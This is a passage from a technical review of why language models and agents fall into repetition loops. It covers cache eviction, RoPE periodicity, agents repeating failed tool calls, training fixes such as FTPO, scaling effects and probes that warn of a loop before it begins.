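The results only weakly support the claim that H2O amplifies loops. On the JSON task, every output looped with a full cache, so H2O could not raise the loop rate. On the other task, H2O raised it by 6.3 points for Qwen and 5.3 for Llama. StreamingLLM, which ignores attention scores, raised it by 3.7 points for both. Losing most of the prompt could explain more than half of H2O's increase. *Random Attention* proposes a policy that would allow a cleaner comparison because it keeps the prompt and selects the other tokens at random.

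*AvoKV-E* (2026) warns that a reasoning model may redo finished work or start looping if the wrong entries are removed from its key-value cache. Some tokens that received little attention had large value vectors, and removing them did a lot of damage.

### Why attention scores repeat in a loop

*LoopGuard* also offers a mathematical argument for why loops last. It concerns rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a common way of giving a model information about position. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a head compares a query with a key, only the difference between the two rotations matters:

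$$s_{t,i} = \sum_j \left(q_t^{(j)}\right)^{\top} R\big(\omega_j (t-i)\big)\, k_i^{(j)}$$

Here *s* is the attention score before the softmax, without the constant scaling. The index *j* numbers the pairs, *R* is a rotation and *ω* sets its speed. The score depends on position only through the distance *t* − *i*.

Now suppose the text repeats every *P* tokens and the unrotated queries and keys do too, so that *q* at position *t* is close to *q* at *t* − *P*, and likewise for the keys. Going back one cycle moves both tokens by *P* and leaves their distance unchanged. Hence

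$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

With a cycle of 30 tokens, the query at position 1,050 gives the key at 1,030 nearly the same score as the query at 1,020 gave the key at 1,000. If the queries differ by at most *δ_q* from one cycle to the next and the keys by at most *δ_k*, the two scores differ by no more than

$$\sum_j \left( \lVert k_{i-P}^{(j)} \rVert\, \delta_q + \lVert q_{t-P}^{(j)} \rVert\, \delta_k + \delta_q \delta_k \right)$$

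If attention also stays on the repeated tail, each head computes nearly the same mixture of values as it did one cycle earlier. The model will then probably produce the same token it did then, which continues the repetition.

This argument relies on the model's internal states already being periodic, so it explains why a loop persists but not how the states become periodic. Part of this assumption holds, but only after the text has started repeating. In the first layer, a query or key before rotation depends only on the token, so identical tokens give identical vectors. In later layers, the vectors also depend on the context, so they repeat only approximately.

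The argument also doesn't explain why the reinforcement curves rise. Constant scores within the tail would suggest a constant probability of continuing, but the measured probability increases with each copy. The paper adds that small disturbances die out if the system pulls its states back towards the cycle, but it doesn't measure whether real models do this. The mathematics applies equally to text the model didn't write, such as a paragraph that a user has pasted 50 times.

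### Two tokens at the onset

Lee and colleagues prevented many loops with a much smaller edit, changing only two tokens at the start of the loop. The first occurrence of the repeated phrase stayed in the context, so a single copy does not make a loop inevitable.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for *ρ*, the probability that a model stays in a loop for one more step. Under top-p sampling, it is

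$$\rho(c) = \frac{a(c)}{a(c) + e(c)}$$

where *c* is the recent context and *a* is the total probability of tokens that continue the loop. The escape mass *e* is the probability of the alternatives that top-p hasn't discarded. Suppose the loop token has a probability of 0.88 and one alternative has 0.04. Then *ρ* is 0.957, and a loop in which every step looks like this has an 11% chance of lasting 50 more steps. Moving another 0.04 from the loop token to the alternative lowers that chance to 1%.

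The researchers used this analysis to repair models shrunk by removing weights, which makes them loop more. Removing part of each layer and then briefly retraining the model raised the loop rate from 5.9% to 12.4% under sampling and from 26.6% to 63.1% under greedy decoding.

One of their two training methods, FOCUS, changes distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities of the original. For a token to which the original gives probability *q*, FOCUS multiplies the usual loss by

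$$w = q^{\beta} + (1-q)^{\gamma}$$

Lee and colleagues say this stops probability from leaking to tokens to which the original gives low probability. By their own gradient formula, though, training with these weights pulls the smaller model towards a target proportional to *wq*. Suppose the original gives one token 95% and divides the rest among many rare tokens. With *β* at 15, as in their experiments, and *γ* at 2, the target gives that token only about 90%. FOCUS may therefore reduce loops mainly by making the smaller model less certain, which would also explain why that model predicts text slightly worse.

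RePAIR, the other method, trains directly on onsets. The smaller model writes a text that loops. The researchers cut it just before the loop and let the original model continue from there. Training then uses the loss

$$\max(0,\; m + \ell^{+} - \ell^{-})$$

where *ℓ⁺* and *ℓ⁻* are the average negative log-probabilities per token of the good and the looping continuation. The loss reaches zero once the good one is ahead by the margin *m*.

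In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter of its width removed, 7.3% of texts looped after ordinary distillation. The rate was 2.2% with RePAIR added, 1.7% with FOCUS, and 0.6% with both. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.1. Whether the texts improved in other ways is less clear, because a language model acting as judge preferred FOCUS and ordinary distillation each 40.1% of the time.

Lee and colleagues then took Wikipedia sentences, repeated each ten times and measured *ρ*. It rose more slowly with FOCUS, and adding RePAIR lowered it further. RePAIR was trained on loops that a model had written, but it also weakened loops that the researchers supplied. This would not be expected if models had a separate tendency to continue their own repetitions.

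### Agents that repeat a failed call

An AI agent writes calls to tools, such as a calendar or a file system, and reads the results. When a call fails, the software usually leaves the call in the context, adds the error message and prompts the model for the next step. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call. In six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the record made repetition more likely.

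The calls contained typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a misspelt tool name. Gumaan compared the log-probability of writing a call *a* before the failure, in context *C*, with its log-probability afterwards. A neutral reply, which acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked, separated the influence of the copied string from that of the error message:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral}) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

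$$\Delta_{\text{message}} = \log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{error}) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})$$

Together, the two terms raised the log-probability by 17.4 on average, or about 1 per token. The copied string accounted for 83% of the effect. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The correct call also became more likely, since it shares most of its tokens with the failed one, but it gained far less.

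Changing the wording of the error message made almost no difference. Quoting the failed call in the message raised the call's log-probability by another 0.7, and a second recorded failure of the same call raised it by 3.3. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on that log-probability. The repeated text was therefore reinforced even though the context explicitly marked it as wrong. These effects don't depend on the model having written the text, because Gumaan wrote the failed calls.

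He then let the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, make its own mistakes on 24 tasks under greedy decoding.

| What happened after a failure | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error message stayed | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Software deleted both | 80% | 67% | 33% |
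| Short description replaced the call | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Call stayed, software blocked exact repeats | 8% | 12% | 42% |

Deleting the failed call produced the most repetition. The deletion restored the context that had led to the mistake, and greedy decoding always produces the same output from the same context. So a model can repeat itself without an earlier copy to attend to, as long as what caused the first attempt remains. The effect would be weaker with random sampling.

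The record of a failure raised the probability of the call in one experiment and reduced repetition in the other because the two had different starting points. The models would never have chosen Gumaan's prepared mistakes under greedy decoding, so copying could only make them more likely. In the free runs, the model had just chosen the call itself and would certainly choose it again in an unchanged context. The 80% is practically the maximum, because the first failure in a run can't be a repeat. A record of the failure reduced repetition from that level even when it contained the harmful string.

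Blocking exact repeats ended most loops, but the model solved no additional tasks. In one run, the model wrote the same failing call five times. With the block, it repeated the call with pieces of the error message added as a new argument.

Larger models copied less in these tests, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating from models this small. But repetition isn't limited to small models. According to *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Gemini-3-Flash made at least one identical repeated call in 30% to 45% of tasks when it planned one step at a time, compared with 1.9% to 5.9% when it planned all its steps together. These figures don't show whether copying caused the repetition, and repeating a call can be sensible if it failed for a temporary reason.

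### Removing a model's earlier replies

Chat software normally feeds a model's earlier replies back to it at every turn. Several groups have removed these replies and measured how the accuracy of later answers changes. They did not study loops, so their results bear on how strongly a model depends on its own text in general.

Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, asked models about short videos, revealing the clues one turn at a time. Deleting the models' earlier replies before the last answer raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Deletion also moves the remaining text to new positions, which might have affected accuracy. When the researchers removed the replies but kept the other tokens' original position numbers, the five open models showed similar gains of 2.2 to 12.6 points.

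The earlier replies also weakened the influence of the video. Suresh and colleagues greyed out the frames that contained the evidence and, for comparison, an equal number of other frames. In all seven models tested, the difference in damage between the two was larger when the earlier replies were removed. This resembles Whisper's loops, where the model used the audio less as repetition began, but these models were giving wrong answers, not looping.

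Results on text tasks are more mixed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations and replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by only 0.027. It rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls but fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because the models needed their earlier code. Among outcomes graded only as right or wrong, the change corrected 51% of failures and turned 15% of successes into failures.

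On 264 conversations, replacing the replies with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the original length raised them by 0.068, so length doesn't explain the effect. Replacing one reply at a time improved the result at some point in 64% of 237 failed or weakened conversations. Some of these might have improved on a second attempt without an edit, so Li and colleagues also reran 40 conversations unedited. Editing one reply raised the score by 0.085 on average compared with these reruns.

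### Does the model's authorship matter here?

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) shortened the history of real conversations in several ways. When each earlier reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary, the models often answered as well as they did with the full history, and sometimes better. With full replies, they tended to rehash what the history already contained.

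Other models had written most of those replies, despite the paper's title, because the main experiments used replies saved from the original conversations. When the researchers gave each model its own replies instead, leaving them out often made little difference to quality. This is some evidence that it doesn't matter whether a model wrote the earlier replies itself, though the study wasn't designed to compare models' own replies directly with those of other models.

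Huang and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 carried over errors or unwanted habits from its earlier replies in about 14% of turns. When they replaced the earlier replies in 96 of these cases with unrelated text of the same length, the carry-over disappeared every time. They conclude that the content of the replies matters more than their length, but this result was almost certain because replacing the replies also removed the errors and habits that could carry over.

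In one response in this test, GPT-5.2 apologised for the random filler in its own turns, writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". It took responsibility for text it had never written, presumably because the text carried the assistant's role label.

Planting errors in a model's earlier replies can make its later answers much less accurate. Suresh and colleagues inserted a wrong answer into the assistant's earlier turns, and accuracy fell by 2.2 to 28.9 points. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models made more mistakes late in a long task when researchers had put more errors into the models' history. This happened in larger models too, but not in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on.

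None of these studies tests the same error under both the user and assistant labels. *Pigeonholing* (2026) comes closest. It placed wrong answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the user's message, but it used at least two errors for the assistant and only one for the user, so the number of errors changed along with the speaker.

### Blocking attention without deleting the text

Li and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen3-14B. They compared replies whose removal had improved the result with replies whose removal had changed nothing. The amount of attention a reply received did not distinguish the two groups.

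They also left the replies in place and blocked attention to them, either only while the model wrote its final answer or at every later position. In the main test, the two groups differed clearly only on function calls, and only when attention was blocked at every later position. In a separate set of tasks about describing data in words, both kinds of blocking had an effect.

These results are probably uneven because a reply can influence the answer even if the model doesn't attend to it when writing that answer. The model's internal vectors at later messages already contain some of the reply's content. Li and colleagues compared replies within the same conversation and found that removing a harmful one changed the vectors at later user messages more than removing a harmless one did, even though the wording of those messages stayed the same.

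## Training experiments on why loops start

OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, learned by imitating reasoning written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. On competition maths problems with greedy decoding, the small model looped in 30% of its responses and the large one in 4%. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) take such gaps as a sign that loops start because the model failed to learn something. On this view, the growing influence of repeated text only makes an existing loop harder to leave.

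### How often the models looped

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

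These occurrences can overlap, so shorter repeated spans meet the criterion sooner. A five-token span meets it after about 125 tokens of looping, while a 100-token span needs about 1,930. A looser threshold of ten tokens and ten occurrences would have raised QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%. When the researchers inspected responses that met only the looser threshold, nearly all were false alarms, such as derivations that kept reusing one expression.

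Looping became rarer as the temperature rose. With greedy decoding, it was also rarer in larger models of the same family. In the R1-Distill-Qwen models, the rate fell from 76% with 1.5 billion parameters to 49% with 7 billion and 37% with 32 billion. All but the two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems, often because they found the answer and then endlessly repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

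A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop as often as the teacher, so the difference in how often they loop must come from imperfect imitation. But we can't tell from this what the student failed to learn. It might be worse at finding the next step, or it might respond more strongly to repeated text.

### Giving the teacher the student's text

Pipis and colleagues also cut off two of the student's looping responses and let the teacher continue them. In the first, which answered a probability problem about twelve letters paired into six words, the student kept restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. Each model wrote five greedy continuations from a point just before the final loop. All five of the student's looped, and none of the teacher's did. The researchers then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of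 0.7. GPT-5 judged that one of the student's and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight.

The other problem was to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The student made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, it found the mistake in all five continuations. Later the student got stuck listing the same sums of three digits. When the teacher took over inside that loop, all five of its greedy continuations also looped.

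The teacher continued the loop even though it hadn't written the looping text. It escaped at the two earlier points, although the text at one of them was already repetitive. Repeated text can apparently keep a model looping whoever wrote it, while what the model has learned affects whether it reaches that point. But this evidence comes from only two problems, and the teacher still escaped the last loop more often than the student when both sampled at temperature 0.7 (34 of 50 continuations against 10).

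### Hard steps and easy steps

Pipis and colleagues prove a simple result about how imperfect learning can produce loops. Suppose there are *n* equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct next step. In the training data, the correct step follows with probability 1 − *p*. With probability *p*, the text instead takes an easy step that is the same in every situation, such as restating a known fact. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them. Training minimises the average loss

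$$\ell = -p \ln q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_i$$

where *q* with the subscript 0 is the learner's probability for the easy step and the other *q*'s are its probabilities for the *n* correct steps. All of them must add up to 1. The minimum is at

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 5. The training data take the correct step 70% of the time, but the learner has to split that 70% among five candidates, so each gets 14%. The easy step keeps its full 30%, so greedy decoding picks it. Three candidates would be enough for this to happen, since each would get about 23%. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, the model will pick it again and keep looping.

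Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. At a temperature of 1, the learner in this example leaves the situation 70% of the time. At 0.2, sampling raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results, so the chance of leaving falls to 10% and the learner takes the easy step nine times, on average, before it leaves. A higher temperature gets the learner out sooner, but it isn't a cure because it doesn't help it identify which of the five steps is right.

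### Loops in a small maze

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a Transformer with 85 million parameters to find routes through small mazes called star graphs. A start point leads to a hub with five branches, each ending in a dead end, and one of the dead ends is the goal. The model receives a shuffled list of connections between numbered points and has to write a route. In the training routes, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

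Only the choice at the hub is hard, because every other point has a single way forward. With long branches, the model never learned to choose correctly. Under greedy decoding it often went back and forth between the start and the hub, and it reached the goal in 5.5% of the mazes, less than the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. At a temperature of 0.2 it returned from the hub to the start 6.2 times on average, somewhat fewer than the nine in the calculation above. The likely reason is that its probability of returning drifted down during the route. With short branches, the model learned the right choice and stopped looping. (These are corrected figures. The researchers retrained their maze models after discovering a mistake in how they had handled padding tokens.)

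Smaller models looped more in this setting. On a version of the short-branch task with more possible point numbers, the 12-layer model still didn't loop under greedy decoding, while a two-layer model returned to the start about 10 times per maze and a one-layer model about 53 times. The small models also gave the jump back to the start more than its 30% share, which the proof doesn't predict.

In another version, the training routes sometimes went down wrong branches. At a temperature of 1, the model trained on them reached the goal in 72% of mazes, but its routes were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. At high temperatures, the student models in the AIME tests rarely looped, but they also wrote longer responses than their teacher.

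### Making the same small mistake each time

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second set of mazes, the training routes followed one of the five branches, chosen at random, to its end and returned to the start if it was wrong. The ideal probability of each branch is 20%. The trained model came close to this, but greedy decoding always takes the most probable branch, even if it is only slightly more probable than the others.

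The model's top choice was the same at two consecutive visits 80% of the time. If its preferences had changed at random from visit to visit, it would soon have tried every branch. Instead, it entered its most visited branch almost 12 times per maze on average and found the goal in only 44% of mazes. Adding a little randomness raised accuracy to about 99% at every temperature tested above zero.

Pipis and colleagues point out that the second-ranked branch also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never picks the second-ranked option. This is good evidence that the model's copying of its previous choices is not the full explanation, but it is not conclusive, because a branch now ranked second may have been the top choice earlier in the same route.

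These loops disappeared when the researchers made already-visited branches 10 percentage points less likely in the training routes. The greedy model then never entered a branch twice, which requires it to use its own record of where it has been. Attention to earlier output can therefore prevent repetition as well as sustain it, depending on the training data.

The record can also do harm when the training data contains no looping examples. In a maze with ten branches, the training routes took the correct branch half the time and otherwise one of four wrong ones, at 12.5% each. Once a route has gone down a wrong branch and come back, a learner that can't identify the correct branch can still tell that this one belongs to the 12.5% group. It spreads the remaining 87.5% over the other nine branches, at 9.7% each, so the branch that has just failed becomes the most probable choice. Pipis and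 colleagues offer this calculation as a possible explanation for why the trained model returned to one branch about 17 times per maze.

### Reinforcement as a catalyst

In the first set of mazes, a greedy model trained on routes that included exploration could loop while its probability of returning to the start stayed near 0.3 throughout. A greedy loop can therefore occur without the reinforcement central to the feedback hypothesis, as long as an easy step stays slightly more probable than each alternative.

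When the researchers replaced one training route in a thousand with a route that only went back and forth between the start and the hub, the probability of returning rose towards 1 as a loop continued. In the version without exploration, at a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns rose from 6.2 to 33.5 and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%.

Such rare examples can have a large effect because repetition is strong evidence of which kind of route the model is reading. An ordinary route makes one round trip from start to hub and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping route always makes it. After *k* round trips, the odds that the route is a looping one are

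$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \left(\frac{1}{0.21}\right)^{k}$$

This gives a probability of 10% after three round trips, 71% after five and 98% after seven. An ideal predictor would also become nearly certain that the loop will continue. So rising confidence in repeated text can be a correct inference from the training data, even when attention is working properly.

Pipis and colleagues call this effect a catalyst, because it strengthens loops that begin for other reasons. They saw the same rise in confidence in both of OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping responses, and it matches the reinforcement curves measured on other models. They suggest that the cause in real models may be a few highly repetitive documents in the training data, but they didn't look for such documents. They also didn't measure attention, so copying heads could be how a model makes this inference. In the mazes without a hard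 step, the effect required one looping route in a hundred. Even then, it made little difference to the number of loops, because sampling usually broke the repetition first.

### Hiding repeated words during training

An older experiment linked repetition to attention more directly. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues sorted the texts in five collections by how often each one repeated word pairs, then trained small GPT-2 models on different portions. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

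They then trained on full collections but hid some of the repetition. For each repeated word pair in a training text, they blocked attention to all its occurrences with probability 0.6, making a separate random choice for each layer. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen words. They did not block attention during generation. The table shows results on Wikipedia articles with greedy decoding.

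| Training | Four-word sequences that were repeats | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.6% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 22.7% | 23.5 |
| Repeated words hidden | 2.1% | 28.3 |

Results on legal documents and web pages followed the same pattern. The models trained with repeated words hidden could attend to repeated words when generating text, but they rarely fell into repetition. This is strong evidence that models learn to rely on repeated words during training and that this reliance contributes to loops.

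Reducing repetition this way also made the models worse at predicting text, as the higher perplexity shows. Some of the reliance on earlier occurrences is useful. When Li and colleagues hid those occurrences from an ordinary model, its predictions became noticeably less confident for words tied to the topic, such as the name of the animal an article describes. Its predictions of grammatical words and stock phrases hardly changed. The researchers didn't check whether their less repetitive models could still copy a name or follow a pattern when asked. A later ablation by Doan and colleagues suggests they might not be able to, since removing induction heads reduced loops but damaged pattern recognition. The control is also imperfect, because it hid the same number of words but not the same kind.

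Li and colleagues regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive text, and the maze experiment with one looping route in a thousand supports this view. Their account also partly explains why language models repeated themselves less after being turned into chat assistants. Llama-2-7B repeated 48% of its word pairs before fine-tuning and 15% after fine-tuning on instructions and answers with little repetition. When it was fine-tuned on Wikipedia passages in the same format instead, it repeated 54%.

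Looping became a problem again with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues found that the Qwen and Phi-4 reasoning models looped heavily, while their instruction-tuned counterparts barely did. This is probably because the reasoning in their training data often restates facts, backtracks and starts again. Easy steps like these can lead a model back to where it was.

### Training on the token where a loop begins

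Several groups now train models on the point where repetition starts. They use final token preference optimization (FTPO), which *Antislop* (2025) introduced to suppress overused phrases. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts it to loops under the name Antidoom. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-centred models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners, applies the method to models with up to 375 billion parameters.

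The model first generates text at low temperatures. A program looks for a unit that repeats at least four times in a row and covers at least 60 characters. It places the onset at the first token of the first repetition, when one full copy is already in the context. That token becomes the rejected one. Up to 20 other tokens that the model considered plausible at the same position become the chosen ones. Training then reduces the loss

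$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon - \Delta_c}\right), \qquad w_c = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon - \Delta_c}{\varepsilon},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

where *C* is the set of chosen tokens, Δ is a chosen token's logit minus the rejected token's, and *ε* is 2. A chosen token that trails the rejected one gets full weight. One that leads by 1 gets half weight, and one that leads by 2 no longer counts. A second term keeps all other logits close to their original values. Training stops early, once about 35% of the chosen tokens are more probable than the rejected one.

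The Jais team measured loops on 3,061 new prompts at three temperatures between 0.1 and 0.6.

| Parameters | Loops before FTPO | After FTPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

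Liquid AI reports similar drops in looping, from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of its own 2.6-billion-parameter model and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Test scores also rose, so other useless output didn't simply replace the loops. Still, the Jais team used the same detector to find training examples and to count the remaining loops. That detector can't detect semantic loops, and neither group reports whether these became more common, as they did when Lazaridis and colleagues edited neurons.

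Older training methods had smaller effects. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a pruned Llama model, two methods that penalise repeated tokens lowered the loop rate from 7.3% to about 5.3%, while their own onset training lowered it to 2.2%. Onset training had a modest advantage over direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training a model to prefer one response over another. DPO reduced repeated four-token sequences from 9.7% to 6.5%, and onset training reduced them to 5.5%.

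Reinforcement learning can also reduce loops if it punishes them. Jais 3's training gave no reward for maths or code answers that hit the length limit, and its reward for following instructions included a penalty for repetition. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* gives loop rates of 15.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 4.3% after preference training and 0.4% after reinforcement learning. But Pipis and colleagues found that a light round of reinforcement learning left Phi-4's loop rate about the same.

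FTPO succeeds without adding any knowledge of maths or code, since all the chosen tokens come from the model itself. Loops can still come from failures of learning, as the maze example shows. Each branch of the maze has a probability of 14%, and the return to the start has 30%. Raising the branches above the return would end the loop even though the model still couldn't tell which branch was right.

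Training at one position doesn't completely remove the tendency. Liquid AI found that a first round of training could expose new loops that began with other tokens, and that training for too long often created loops. In its list of tokens that begin loops, "the" was the most common, at 11% of cases, while "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together made up 8%. That is a smaller share than Duan and colleagues' account of hesitation words might suggest. Hesitation may still come before a loop, since the list records only the first token of the first repetition.

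### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found fewer loops in larger models, and *LoopGuard* reports the same trend. But Duan and colleagues found "no significant correlation" between looping and size and concluded that capacity isn't the problem. The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Task | Decoding | What counts as a loop | Effect of size |
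|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | Competition maths | Temperature 0, no penalty | The same 30 tokens at least 20 times | Larger models in a family loop less |
| *Jais 3* | Chat, maths and code | Temperatures 0.1 to 0.6 | A unit four times in a row, at least 60 characters | Fewer loops up to 32 billion parameters, then little change |
| Duan and colleagues | Long arithmetic and puzzles | Temperature 0.6, mild penalty | Digits repeating for over 500 tokens, or repeating sentences | No significant correlation |

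Much of the disagreement disappears if we compare models within a family and count Duan and colleagues' two kinds of loop separately. In Qwen3, statement loops fell from 10.4% with 8 billion parameters to 5.4% with 14 billion and 4.3% with 32 billion. Numerical loops rose across the same sizes, from 18.9% to 22.0% and 26.4%, so the total barely changed. In the R1-Distill-Qwen models, statement loops fell from 45% with 7 billion parameters to 36% with 32 billion. Duan and colleagues' data therefore agree with Pipis and colleagues' results on repeated sentences, at least in these two families.

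The rise in numerical loops may partly come from correct answers with long runs of repeating digits, which a larger model might be more likely to write out. The AIME results include too few loops to test this explanation, because Duan and colleagues used only 30 problems and no model looped on more than three.

Differences in training can outweigh differences in size. Among Duan and colleagues' reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the total loop rate ranged from 15% to 62%. Comparing models from different families will therefore hide a moderate effect of size. The best evidence that capacity matters comes from the maze experiment, where the three models had the same training and differed only in the number of layers. Lee and colleagues' pruned models looped more than twice as often as the original, which also suggests that capacity matters.

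The benefit of size also seems to shrink. Li and colleagues tested models from Meta's OPT family and found that repetition dropped sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters but remained high even at 66 billion. Pipis and colleagues suspect that for a model of any size, some problems will be hard enough to make it loop. If so, larger models will loop less on a fixed set of problems only as long as those problems keep getting easier for them. One could check this by choosing problems for each model so that all the models solve the same share, then comparing how often they loop.

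## Detecting a loop before it begins

If a signal appears inside a model only after a passage has repeated, the repetition may have produced it. A signal that appears before the passage first occurs can't be a reaction to copies of that passage. It may help cause the loop, or the signal and the loop may share a cause, such as a problem the model can't solve, and timing alone doesn't show which.

To use timing this way, researchers need to know where each loop starts and how often the same signal appears when no loop follows. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that requires both, called PREWARN (pre-onset warning evaluation).

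### Finding where each loop starts

They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Apertus-8B, an open model developed in Switzerland. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, medicine and general instructions. The temperature was 0.7, *p* was 0.9 and each response was limited to 4,096 tokens. On the main test prompts, 3.2% of Apertus's responses, 7.8% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's fell into a loop that continued until the token limit.

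Claude Sonnet 5 read every response that hit the limit and, if it found a loop, quoted the words where the loop began. The onset is the first token of the repeated passage's first occurrence, so an alarm raised before the onset comes before any copy of the passage exists. Four reviewers then checked all 1,024 of Claude's verdicts on the test responses by hand. They confirmed at least 97% of the loops for each model, but moved the onset in 26% of the confirmed loops from Apertus, 13% from Mistral and 8% from Llama.

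The main monitors in the study are linear probes, small classifiers that turn the model's internal vector *h* at token *t* into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s_t = \sigma\big(w^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(h_t) + b\big)$$

Here *w* and *b* are learned, "norm" rescales the vector, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probes were trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. A frozen probe leaves the language model unchanged.

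PREWARN sets the alarm threshold on a separate group of responses. With a false-alarm budget of 5%, it picks the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy responses, those without a lasting loop, trigger an alarm at any token. The threshold then stays fixed for the test. If *A* is the set of looping responses that trigger an alarm, *α* the token of the first alarm and *o* the onset, then

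$$\text{early-warning rate} = \frac{|\{r \in A : \alpha_r < o_r\}|}{|A|}$$

### An almost perfect score without a single warning

Researchers usually grade such monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen looping response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-looping one, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

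De Negri and colleagues included a rule that uses only response length. It gives a score of 1 to the last token of any response that reaches 4,096 tokens and 0 to every other token. All looping responses reach this limit by definition, but only 0.2% of Apertus's healthy responses do. When a looping response is paired with a healthy one, the rule therefore ranks the looping response higher in 99.8% of pairs and ties in the rest, for an AUROC of 0.999. It does about as well on the other two models. But it always raises the alarm at the final token, which for Apertus is a median of 3,276 tokens after the loop began.

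AUROC doesn't capture this timing because it is calculated from only the highest score in each response, wherever that score occurs. The researchers demonstrated the problem with one Apertus probe at a budget of 1%. Its first alarm came before the onset in 43% of the loops that triggered one. When they shuffled the scores within each response, this rose to 96%. When they kept only the highest score, the figure fell to 2%. The AUROC was 0.9991 in all three cases.

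### How often the alarm came first

The table shows results at the 5% budget. The first figure in each cell is the early-warning rate, which covers only loops that triggered an alarm. The second is the share of all loops with an alarm before onset, which is the early-warning rate multiplied by the share of loops that triggered an alarm. The chance level comes from random alarms, which go off with a fixed probability at every token.

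| What the monitor reads | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random alarms) | 25% / 8% | 34% / 10% | 17% / 6% |
| Repetition within the last 1,024 to 4,096 tokens | 30% / 28% | 36% / 35% | 20% / 20% |
| How often the latest run of tokens has occurred before | 14% / 14% | 30% / 24% | 7% / 6% |
| The model's confidence (low entropy) | 11% / 11% | 12% / 10% | 8% / 7% |
| Internal vectors (frozen probe) | 66% / 66% | 59% / 59% | 26% / 26% |

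The frozen probes gave the most warnings on every model. Their median first alarm came 172 tokens before the loop began on Apertus and 137 tokens before on Llama, but 108 tokens after on Mistral. Mistral's loops also began earlier, typically around token 410, compared with 820 for Apertus and 1,140 for Llama, so there was less text in which an alarm could precede the loop.

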